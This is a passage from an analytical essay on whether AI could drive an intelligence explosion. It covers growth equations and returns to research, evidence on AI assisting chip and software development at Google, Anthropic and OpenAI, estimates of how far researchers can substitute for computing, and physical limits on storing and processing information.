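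He then called his own assumption "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. To his surprise, speed still became infinite in a finite time under weaker assumptions, such as speed growing only as the square of knowledge. Hal Finney, in a message that Robin Hanson (1999) quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec*, objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people.

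All these models also assume that the designers' thinking is the only part of the work that takes time. Real chip designers wait for factories to be ready, for trial chips to come back and for tests to finish. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky himself later imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future. He thought it would be very wrong to expect Moore's law to run ten times as fast. The engineers would get their simulations back sooner, but they would still think at human speed and wait for the same factories.

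Even if the engineers themselves ran on the faster computers, they would still have to wait for factories and tests. In an invented example, thinking takes 12 of the original 18 months and speeds up with the hardware, while factories and tests take the other 6 and do not speed up. Successive doublings would then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching 6 months but never falling below it, so computer speed would not become infinite in a finite time. The designers would still achieve 16 doublings in ten years, a factor of about 65,000, compared with a factor of about 100 at a steady 18 months per doubling.

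Greater intelligence could reduce the number of tests the designers need. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated investigators who differed only in how well they chose which idea to test next, with each test taking the same time for all of them. Even an investigator who always picked the best available idea needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took 1. Testing software is closer to the fast case, and testing a new way of making chips is closer to the slow one.

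### A single equation for growth

Economists who model recursive improvement often use one equation for all these possibilities:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ.

A is the level of ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k sets the time scale, and r is the returns parameter, which says how strongly present ability raises the rate of improvement. Suppose ability starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The solutions for three values of r are then

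- r = 0.5: A = (1 + t/2)²
- r = 1: A = eᵗ
- r = 1.5: A = 1/(1 − t/2)².

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | none |

When r is 1.5, ability becomes infinite at exactly two years. The curve has a vertical asymptote there, and the equation gives no value for any later time. This is the mathematical sense of "singularity", although Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use such equations usually expect them to fail before the asymptote.

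The parameter r also determines how the doubling time changes. Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before, which is 41% longer if r is 0.5, equally long if r is 1, and 29% shorter if r is 1.5. The series of doubling times of 18, 9 and 4.5 months corresponds to r = 2.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, with a constant generation time, corresponds to r = 1. Doubling ability then doubles the rate of improvement, and ability grows by the same percentage every year. Whether this counts as an explosion depends on the percentage. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, but 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years.

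Any value of the exponent r above 1 produces an asymptote. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that with the same starting values the asymptote comes at 10 units of time when r is 1.1 and at 100 when r is 1.01. With r at 1.01, people would see almost ordinary exponential growth for decades, so they could learn that r is above 1 and still have little idea when to expect an explosion.

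### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones built a model of research in 1995 that gives r a meaning in terms of how researchers work. Ord restates it as

dA/dt = δ × Lᵡ × A¹⁻ᵝ, with the exponent χ usually written λ.

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 68%. The number β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a given team can achieve by 29%.

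If the number of researchers stays constant, growth in this model is slower than exponential. Jones explained the steady exponential growth of technology by the growing number of researchers. With AI, the technology itself can supply them. Let A be the efficiency of AI programs that already do research as well as people, and let C be the amount of computing hardware. The number of machine researchers is then L = C × A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

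dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

If C is constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers but also makes the remaining ideas harder to find. Growth accelerates if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. Ord cautions that this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence, since the programs come to need less computing power to run but don't become cleverer.

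Solomonoff thought that λ could exceed 1 for machines. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that human scientists share ideas only through speech and writing, which carry very little information, whereas every part of a large machine can have rapid access to every other part. Multiplying the machine's capacity by n would then multiply its scientific output by much more than n. He gave no evidence for this, and the losses from coordination that Finney described suggest the opposite.

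There is much better evidence that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Regulators in the United States approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more labour and capital into that research. Thorstad concludes that we should expect the same decline in productivity when machines try to improve machines.

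But the chip figures weaken the argument less than they seem to. If Moore's law doubled the number of transistors every two years, it produced about 21 doublings over those 43 years. Research increased eighteen-fold over the same period, or about 14% per doubling. If machines did the research and each doubling also doubled their number, the workforce would grow by 100% per doubling, when only about 14% was needed. In Jones's model with λ = 1, this makes β about 0.2 and r about 1.8. A lower λ doesn't reverse the result, because the same history then implies a lower β. With λ = 0.5, r is about 1.4.

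This calculation assumes that machines can replace everything the eighteen-fold increase paid for, including laboratories and equipment, and that twice the transistors bring twice the researchers. The second assumption has become doubtful, because the graphics cards of 2020 and 2025 show that packing more transistors into a chip no longer makes arithmetic much cheaper. However, the workforce needs to grow by only 14% with each doubling of transistors to keep r from falling below 1. That figure is an average over four decades, and the next doubling may require much more.

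### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

When modellers use the equation dA/dt = k × Aʳ, everything faster than an exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A × log A.

Ability then grows as A₀ raised to the power eᵗ, where A₀ is its starting level. Starting from 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. The percentage growth rate rises forever, yet ability is finite at every moment. To test whether growth has an asymptote in general, Ord adds up the time needed for each small gain, which is the integral of 1/f(A) when dA/dt = f(A). There is an asymptote if the total time to reach infinity is finite.

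Moravec had found nearly the same equation in 2003, and Kurzweil preferred it because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In one plausible interpretation, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. But only a narrow range of equations gives this kind of growth, and a small change in the effect of duplication would put a process outside that range.

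The generation time makes such growth much more likely. A differential equation assumes that each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next, but designers have to finish a machine before it can help them. Suppose that ability rises by its own square in each round. If ability starts at 1, the continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time. In separate rounds, ability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. Each number is finite, and if every round takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

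An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Halving the time each round, from 18 months to 9, 4.5, 2.25 and so on, satisfies this condition. Rounds of 18, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, where the nth round takes 18/n months, don't satisfy it because their total grows without limit. When the condition holds, even the same small improvement every round produces an asymptote. No improvement per round, however large, can produce one if the generation time has a minimum above zero.

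Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines take over the work and shorten each generation, settle into a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. In Burtsev's model, too, the delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how fast the effect can grow, however many researchers there are.

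But an intelligence explosion in Good's sense can happen without an asymptote, because it requires only that ability rise far above the human level in a short time. If the nth round takes 18/n months, for example, a million rounds would take less than 22 years.

Ord's results also imply that an explosion is harder to recognise. If some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a modeller who assumed the standard equation would infer that r is above 1 and that an asymptote lies ahead. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would be no asymptote. Whether there is one depends on how growth behaves at every later level of ability, which nobody can measure in advance.

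### What A measures

An estimate of r also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, used computer chess to argue against Good. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the programs' efficiency grew exponentially. On this view, exponential growth in inputs brings only linear gains in ability.

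Ord answers that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Each additional 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Growth can be faster than exponential on one scale and not on the other, but changing scales can't remove an asymptote, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

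Some changes of scale can make a measure go to infinity even if nothing remarkable happens. If a machine makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Similarly, METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, and this length could go to infinity while the model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

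Chess ratings do support a more modest objection. Good's argument depends on gains leading to better machine designs, whichever scale people use to measure them, and a program can improve at chess for thirty years without learning to design anything.

### Whether anyone has justified the growth premise

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires extraordinary growth, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has supplied it. He doesn't claim that such an explosion is physically impossible. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Defenders have to show that such growth would continue across many orders of magnitude, which is a much stronger claim than saying it could begin.

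On the evidence available, Thorstad is right about the burden of proof. Good's "unquestionably" is not justified, because his inference is compatible with gains that shrink to nothing. Chalmers names the missing premise but does not show that it holds over a wide range of abilities. The history of chips suggests that r need not stay below 1 just because ideas get harder to find, but this evidence comes from human researchers working on one technology, which companies have improved in fairly regular steps.

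Ord defends using such equations even though they eventually fail. An equation with an asymptote can describe growth well over a large range, and explain why it is speeding up, before something outside the equation limits it. World population is an example. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years population had grown at a percentage rate roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology could feed more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the data and calculated that population would become infinite in 2026. By that year growth had been slowing for decades, because parents in richer countries had fewer children, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

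## How far machines already improve the design of machines

Computers already help improve computers through two feedback loops. In the much slower loop, they help engineers design chips for faster computers. Software has done most of the detailed work of chip design for decades, but each finished design still takes months to manufacture. In the faster loop, AI systems help researchers write the software that trains the next AI systems, using existing chips. At least one leading AI developer now uses AI to write most of its code, though people still choose the research problems and judge the results. Economists estimate that the software loop is near the threshold at which progress would keep accelerating by itself, but they disagree about whether it is above or below it.

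### Computers that help design chips

By the 1980s a chip had too many transistors for people to draw by hand. Engineers began to describe what a circuit should do in a language such as Verilog, and programs worked out which logic gates were needed and where to put the gates and wires. Those programs run on chips that earlier versions helped to design, so a weak form of recursive improvement has been going on for about forty years. It helped to sustain Moore's law without causing runaway acceleration, and companies still had to put far more research into chips than before.

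Engineers kept the job of floorplanning, which means deciding where the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories, should go. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to do it. The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, places the blocks one at a time and gets a score at the end, based mainly on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that human experts took months to make. Google has used it on several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs.

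Other specialists disputed the result. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that it often did worse than a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Igor Markov argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google had compared its system with weak alternatives and withheld the data outsiders needed to check it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's team had used far less computing power, stopped training too early and skipped pre-training, in which the network is first trained on other chips. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, reviewed it and issued an addendum but did not retract it.

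The complaint about pre-training is fair, since the method was meant to learn from earlier chips. But Google's best evidence comes from its own chips, which outsiders cannot test. The dispute, though bitter, matters less for recursive improvement, because even the gains Google claims are modest. Google reports that AlphaChip's layouts for the 2024 TPU had wires 6.2% shorter on average than those of its human designers.

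AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on both chips and software. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve removed unneeded bits from the Verilog code for a circuit that multiplies tables of numbers. Google's engineers checked the change and planned to include it in an upcoming TPU. According to DeepMind's paper, the ordinary design software also found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

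AlphaEvolve did more for software, where it sped up one of the routines used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. An AI system has therefore sped up the training of AI systems, but halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of that size.

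Engineers send a finished chip design to the factory in a step called tape-out. *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year* (Reuters, 2025) reports that this usually costs tens of millions of dollars and that the finished chip takes about six months to arrive. If the chip doesn't work, the engineers have to find the fault and tape out again. Once it works, volume production and installation in data centres follow. Even if machines did all the design work instantly and every chip worked first time, a six-month wait would allow at most 20 rounds of improvement in ten years.

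### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Improving software requires no factory, so this loop can run much faster. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from the companies running it. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders know only what the laboratories choose to publish about the most advanced work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed account of AI's role in building AI. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines rather than their value.

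Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to discount the staff's estimate. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging how much the tools help.

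Anthropic gets a more objective measure from a test it repeats with every new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

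Real training is unlikely to become 52 times as fast. Anthropic notes that the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also shows that improving one part of a job has a limited effect when the other parts stay the same. If two necessary processes each take half the computing, and a model cuts the computing for one of them by a factor of 52, the whole job becomes slightly less than twice as fast. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already gets 50% of what a chip could deliver can at most double its speed.

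In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June their total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.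 These numbers measure how much people use the agents, and an agent may spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or the reverse.

### The steps that still wait for people

When one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 80% of the time in a project and machines make it eight times as fast, the whole project becomes 3.3 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast.

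Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so the company also has Claude check every change. It estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. In Burtsev's model of recursive improvement, the strength of the feedback depends on what fraction of the machines' contributions survives review, testing and integration. Better reviewing can therefore strengthen the feedback even if the AI models stay the same.

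OpenAI reports that in the six months to July 2026, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. High-level planning still accounts for a minimal fraction of the text that its agents produce.

The hardest step to hand over to machines is deciding what to try. Anthropic looked for moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time in 129 such cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This comparison favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the human's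 next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative, since both models faced the same test.

Agents do best when a program can score their work. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which a group of agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

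The results are much weaker without such a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the resulting studies. Two cases are very few, but they fit the much larger survey by Chen and colleagues, which found that systems improve themselves most where a formal proof or a running program can check the answer and least where the only check is the model's own judgment. Chen and colleagues add that no checker can determine what is worth checking.

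Anthropic says that AI research rarely depends on great ideas. Most of it is making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. On this view, people who only choose directions can each steer far more projects than before. That would raise the pace of research by some multiple, but it wouldn't by itself keep the pace rising, because the number of people who can steer is limited.

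### Whether more researchers help without more computing

Machine researchers can think up many ideas, but they have to test them, usually by training models, which takes chips. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, a thousand times as many researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use it. But they might also plan their experiments better and so need fewer.

Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the number of researchers, each starting at 1. If both matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research output is

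(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Now multiply the researchers by 1,000 and leave the computing power alone.

| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times as much |
| 0.5 | about twice as much |
| close to 0 | hardly any more |

When σ is above 1, more researchers can always make up for a lack of computing power, but when it is below 1, adding researchers only raises output toward a ceiling. In this example, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is double the starting output.

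Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of four laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that responds to such a change by buying disproportionately more computing per employee can evidently substitute one for the other. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that machine researchers could make a lot of progress on a fixed stock of chips.

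Researchers may need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another specification, which replaced a laboratory's raw computing power with the number of such large experiments it could afford. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to pay, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

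The two estimates have opposite implications for whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion can happen as long as the growing number of machine researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the condition in Jones's growth model. If σ is below 1, it can happen only if every improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. But if improvements did get easier in this way, a fixed staff of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

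Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that laboratories spent on research. They took a ratio from a press report, which said that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied it to every laboratory in every year. A different but constant ratio would not affect their estimates. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be "badly wrong", because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI later estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs and 90% on experiments, nearly the reverse of the split that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Whitfill and Wu's staff numbers also include people in operations and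 product jobs, and they filled in many missing salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power that researchers devoted to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59.2%, but they shifted enough to other models to offset about 85% of the fall. This is a small piece of newer evidence that the researchers were not short of ideas, since more of the chips would otherwise have stood idle. OpenAI says that computing power may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

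Machines could get round the constraint by learning more from small experiments. If a researcher can predict how a method will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu assume that machines will be no better at this than people are. If machines are better, the number of useful experiments could rise without new chips. But the benefits of some methods appear only at full scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that methods had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Better methods might therefore bring little improvement until developers have bigger computers.

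### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues break the software loop into three links. Research effort makes training methods more efficient, more efficient methods make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of each link is the percentage change in the result for each 1% change in the cause. If the product of the three strengths exceeds 1, progress keeps speeding up even when the number of people and chips stays fixed.

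They measure the strength of the link from effort to efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Methods have become about three times as efficient each year, and they estimate that research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the strength of this link is 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To close the loop, a gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% for each point.

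They had no good measurement of how much each point adds to productivity, so they made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's staff believed, each point has added about 9%. For each point to add 15%, productivity would have had to grow more than ninefold. They concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

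Even 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely exaggerated, and engineers' labour is only one input to research. The calculation also mixes two models, since Anthropic's staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But 9% could also be too low, because it is an average over more than a year and the latest points may have brought more than the earlier ones.

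The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast methods are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that rate. With the rest of their calculation unchanged, the estimates give the following thresholds.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, large training runs) | 18% |
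| 3-fold (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho, 2026) | 7% |

With Ho's estimate of tenfold, 9% would already be enough, which would reverse the conclusion. But if methods have recently improved that fast, research effort has probably grown faster too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

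The newest estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The usual growth equation implies that enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since some number of first-year computer science students could then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, a machine either can or can't do a given research task. Progress can raise the share of tasks that machines can do (capability) or the amount of work they get from each chip on those tasks (efficiency).

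Self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If only capability grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less computing power for each. Tadepalli estimated capability growth from METR's measurements of task length and efficiency growth from published studies, and calculated a return for each. Both returns have to be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

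| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates pass, but the one for efficiency passes only narrowly. Tadepalli ran simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. That share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

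This is more favourable to an explosion than the result of Cunningham and colleagues, but the 49% isn't a forecast. Tadepalli's model covers only whether machines' thinking can replace people's, and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the true chance is much lower. The results of the two papers both depend on how fast training methods are becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The laboratories could narrow that range by publishing how much computing power they have used to train their recent models.

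A loop that passed the threshold might also speed up progress in only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in narrow tasks whose results a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems. Models could then keep getting better at making training cheaper without improving as quickly at most other work. Narrow progress might still help with that other work, for example if a system searching for cheaper training found a way for models to learn from very few examples.

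All these estimates hold the supply of chips fixed, although in practice it grows. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and more chips make better models. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens within individual companies, where it can speed up progress even if the rest of the economy hardly changes. They expect the wider economic loop to be slower than the software loop because people have to build the data centres and factories.

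## The limits physics sets on storing and processing information

The laws of physics limit how many bits an object can hold and how many operations it can perform each second, however well it is designed. They also set a minimum amount of heat that it must release for every bit it erases. People can't escape these limits for long by building more machines, because nothing travels faster than light. Exponential growth in computing therefore has to end, but the limits are so far beyond present machines that they are almost useless for predicting when.

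### How much a brain-sized object could store

According to the Bekenstein bound, the number of bits in an object can be at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2).

R is the radius of a sphere that just encloses the object, and E is its total energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass. The constants are c, the speed of light, and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The bits in the formula are those needed to describe the object's exact state, so they include far more than the data stored in it.

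The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived the bound by imagining a box falling into a black hole. Entropy measures how many different states the box could be in, and so how much information it could hold. Total entropy never falls, so the black hole must gain at least as much entropy as the box had. A black hole's entropy depends on its surface area, and the box's energy and size determine how much that area grows. A small, light box that held too much information would make total entropy fall, so no such box can exist.

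A brain is roughly a ball with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 7 centimetres. Its total energy is 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules, so the most it could hold is 2.7 × 10⁴² bits. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. Memory would have to double about 91 times to get from his estimate to that limit, which would take 137 years at 18 months per doubling. If memory doubled only every 2.5 years, Epoch AI's rate for arithmetic per dollar, it would take 229 years.

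Physicists have proposed several kinds of object that seem to hold more information than the bound allows for their energy, such as ones made from many species of nearly massless particles. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein examined these cases and argued that the bound holds in each. It can fail for matter already collapsing inside a black hole, but this exception has no practical use for computer memory.

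Bekenstein (2014), in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, called the bound too weak to be useful in practice for limiting the capacity of a planned computer memory. He derived tighter limits for ordinary matter by counting mainly its heat energy and leaving out its mass. These limits are lower by a factor of roughly the speed of light divided by the speed of sound in the material. In brain tissue that factor is about 200,000, so the limit falls to about 10³⁷ bits, which removes nearly 18 of the 91 doublings.

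A black hole with a radius of 7 centimetres would hold about 10⁶⁸ bits, the most that anything of that size can hold, but it would weigh as much as eight Earths. According to *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics*, the bound based on energy is many orders of magnitude tighter for everyday objects than the one based on area.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit releases at least

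kT ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Several experiments have since confirmed it.

The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. If a memory cell ends up as 0 whether it started as 0 or as 1, the information about its starting value must still exist somewhere else. The computer may have just moved it to another memory cell. If it has instead gone into the random motion of molecules, it has become heat and nobody can recover it.

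Carlsmith's ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a computer running on the brain's 20 watts comes from Landauer's limit and assumes that each FLOP erases one bit. Present chips use far more energy per operation. Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the power of a server with eight H100 chips as about 10 kilowatts. At each chip's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the server uses 1.25 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, about 440 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit.

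That comparison overstates the gap, because a circuit that multiplies two numbers overwrites many intermediate results. If one operation erases 1,000 bits, a round number used for illustration, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 440,000. Even the larger gap is only 29 doublings, compared with the 91 that the Bekenstein bound leaves for memory. Heat is therefore a much closer limit than the Bekenstein bound for chips that work as today's do.

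### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to all computing. Von Neumann was wrong to suppose, in the 1950s, that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of heat. Changing a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0 loses no information, because the input can be worked out from the result, so in principle it need not release any heat. AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs give 0.

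In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible operations. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, leaving the first two unchanged. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits, so no information is lost.

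Reversible computing requires extra memory. An ordinary AND gate outputs one bit, while the Toffoli gate outputs three, and the extra bits accumulate over a long computation. Erasing them would release at least Landauer's minimum heat for each bit erased. Bennett's solution was to copy the answer and then run the computation backwards, which returns the extra bits to their starting values. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the machine still needs memory for the extra bits until it has reset them.

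Reversible circuits also lose less energy only if they switch slowly. Cutting the loss per operation tenfold typically means running the circuit about ten times slower, so matching the original speed takes ten times as many circuits. Errors also make some energy loss unavoidable. Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a machine that corrects its errors has to get rid of the wrong bits, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. By then, engineers had already built reversible circuits that wasted considerably less energy than conventional ones. Getting past Landauer's limit is therefore possible, but it would take a different kind of computer that needs more hardware for the same speed.

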